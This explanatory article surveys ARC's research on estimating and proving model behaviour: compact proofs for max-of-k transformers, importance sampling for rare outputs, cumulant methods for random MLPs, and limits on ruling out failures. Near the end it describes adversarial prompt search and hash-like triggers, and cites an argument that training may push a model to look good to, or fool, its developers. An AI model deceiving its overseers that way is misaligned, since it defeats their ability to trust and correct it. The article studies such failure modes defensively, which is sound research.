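A mechanistic estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a proof can guarantee that a model is right on at least a certain share of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such bounds for 151 small transformers whose task was to output the largest of several numbers. Earlier in 2024, in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu had looked for a way to estimate, without a guarantee, the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer on the same kind of task.

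The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. For inputs of four numbers between 1 and 64, that takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the mechanism to cover many inputs at once, such as all those with the same largest number. But it must allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't analyse, so it can count an input as right only if the margin from the mapped part exceeds the largest possible effect of the rest. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore usually lower than the true accuracy.

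Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof and how close its bound came to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. A major obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no structure to exploit. Suppose that 1,000 unexplained terms can each change a margin by 0.01 in either direction. A proof must allow for the possibility that they all change it in the same direction, for a total of 10, so it can't certify an answer with a margin of 4. If their directions are independent, the terms typically add up to only about 0.3, and the same answer would be practically certain under a mechanistic estimate. Analysing the terms individually would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof.

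### Rare outputs from small language models

In 2024, Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested ways of estimating how often rare events occur in transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew the tokens of each prompt independently at random, and counted an event when the model gave its highest score to one particular token, such as "tree". According to Hilton, they chose tokens whose rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and they measured the true rates with about a billion runs.

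Importance sampling gave the best results. It makes the event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose "tree" gets the highest score only if the prompt contains a certain word, which normally appears in one prompt in 1,000. A researcher puts the word into half of the prompts, so each event now counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of an event. If 50 of 10,000 prompts sampled this way produce "tree", the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 100,000. The same number of ordinary prompts would produce it only 0.1 times on average. Hilton and Wu used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the event more likely. One version raised the frequency of those tokens, and another moved from prompt to prompt by swapping tokens.

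The paper's best method based on internal activations splits the final activations from each run into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs give ten billion combinations, and uses sorting to avoid checking them one by one. This did better than ordinary sampling and than fitting a normal distribution, which misjudged the extremes, but worse than importance sampling.

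The result is weak evidence against using a map for this purpose, because the activation method used only the last layer and did not draw on any explanation of how the network computes its output. Importance sampling also has a weakness that these random prompts would not reveal. It needs to find inputs that make the event more likely, and Hilton points out that a trigger could work like a cryptographic hash, easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

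### Networks with random weights

ARC next studied untrained networks, since these have no learned structure to explain. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over normally distributed inputs. They calculated how each layer changes the distribution of the activations instead of running inputs through the network.

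For example, suppose a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its output has a mean of 1 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer receives this output minus half the output of a second, independent neuron with the same distribution. Its input has a mean of 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.34 ≈ 0.43. If we treat that input as normally distributed too, the neuron's average output is about 0.37.

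The exact answer is 0.32. The estimate is off because a combination of only two such outputs is far from normally distributed. A combination of 256 is usually much closer, so the method becomes more accurate as networks get wider. Wu and colleagues reduce the error further by tracking cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. When the method tracks orders up to K in a wide network, the average squared error is proportional to 1 ÷ width^K. With K = 2, doubling the width cuts this error to about a quarter.

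With 256 neurons in each layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has made a serious effort to speed them up.

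The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear step with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many runs would have a 99% chance of missing the event. Their method outperformed every alternative they tested until the probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million. This is good evidence that one can deduce the rate of an event too rare to sample, but only in untrained networks.

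ARC has matched sampling on several other random problems, including random logical formulas in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Trained networks are harder because the method keeps only low-order departures from a normal distribution, and training can make particular high-order departures important. According to ARC, the estimator would need information about which high-order departures to track, updated at every training step. ARC's closest result is partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights.

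Deep random networks remain difficult as well. ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, ran a competition in 2026 to improve on these methods. The networks had eight layers at first, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32. The contestant jamesrahenry reported that running the network on random inputs still worked best in that phase, although some entries combined such runs with formulas.

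### Claiming that something never happens

A model with a very low failure rate can still fail on many prompts. GPT-2 small has about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, so a failure rate of one in 10^18 would mean failing on about 10^76 of them. Ruling out failures entirely requires a firm limit on the remainder. In the example with three conditions, that means proving that nothing else in the network can cause the failure. A mechanistic estimate does not provide such a limit, because under the matching sampling principle its error is expected to be small only on average.

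Proving a limit of this kind seems infeasible for large models, because small errors add up in the worst case and a larger network has more of them. Even in the 67-million-weight language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, deleting the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces changed the output almost completely. A proof would have to show that prompts never produce such combinations, or else allow for them.

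But many decisions need only a better estimate. Suppose a model answers a trillion prompts a year. A failure rate of one in a billion means about 1,000 failures a year, while one in 10^18 means about one failure in a million years. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100 would still distinguish these cases, but sampling a million prompts would not. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could also use such estimates in training, to teach a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training examples. So far, they have only used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

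This answer is convincing as long as the prompts resemble those the estimate assumes. An attacker who can make two of the three conditions hold raises the failure rate from one in 10^18 to one in a million. Developers could repeat the estimate for such prompts if they thought of them. If an attacker can search freely for a prompt that causes the failure, whether one exists matters much more than the average rate.

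Nobody can yet deduce even an ordinary success rate for a large model. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that he can give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but he can't predict the result by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that every such result has a good explanation, but puts the odds below 50% that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, this could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

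A method for large models would also have to cover more than a single run. When asked, Hilton agreed that it would need to follow a model through a long answer, including any programs the model calls, and admitted that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

The weights also do not show what people will ask. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning this from samples and using deduction only for the model. It argues that training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised people's questions that way. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers choose questions to make the model fail.
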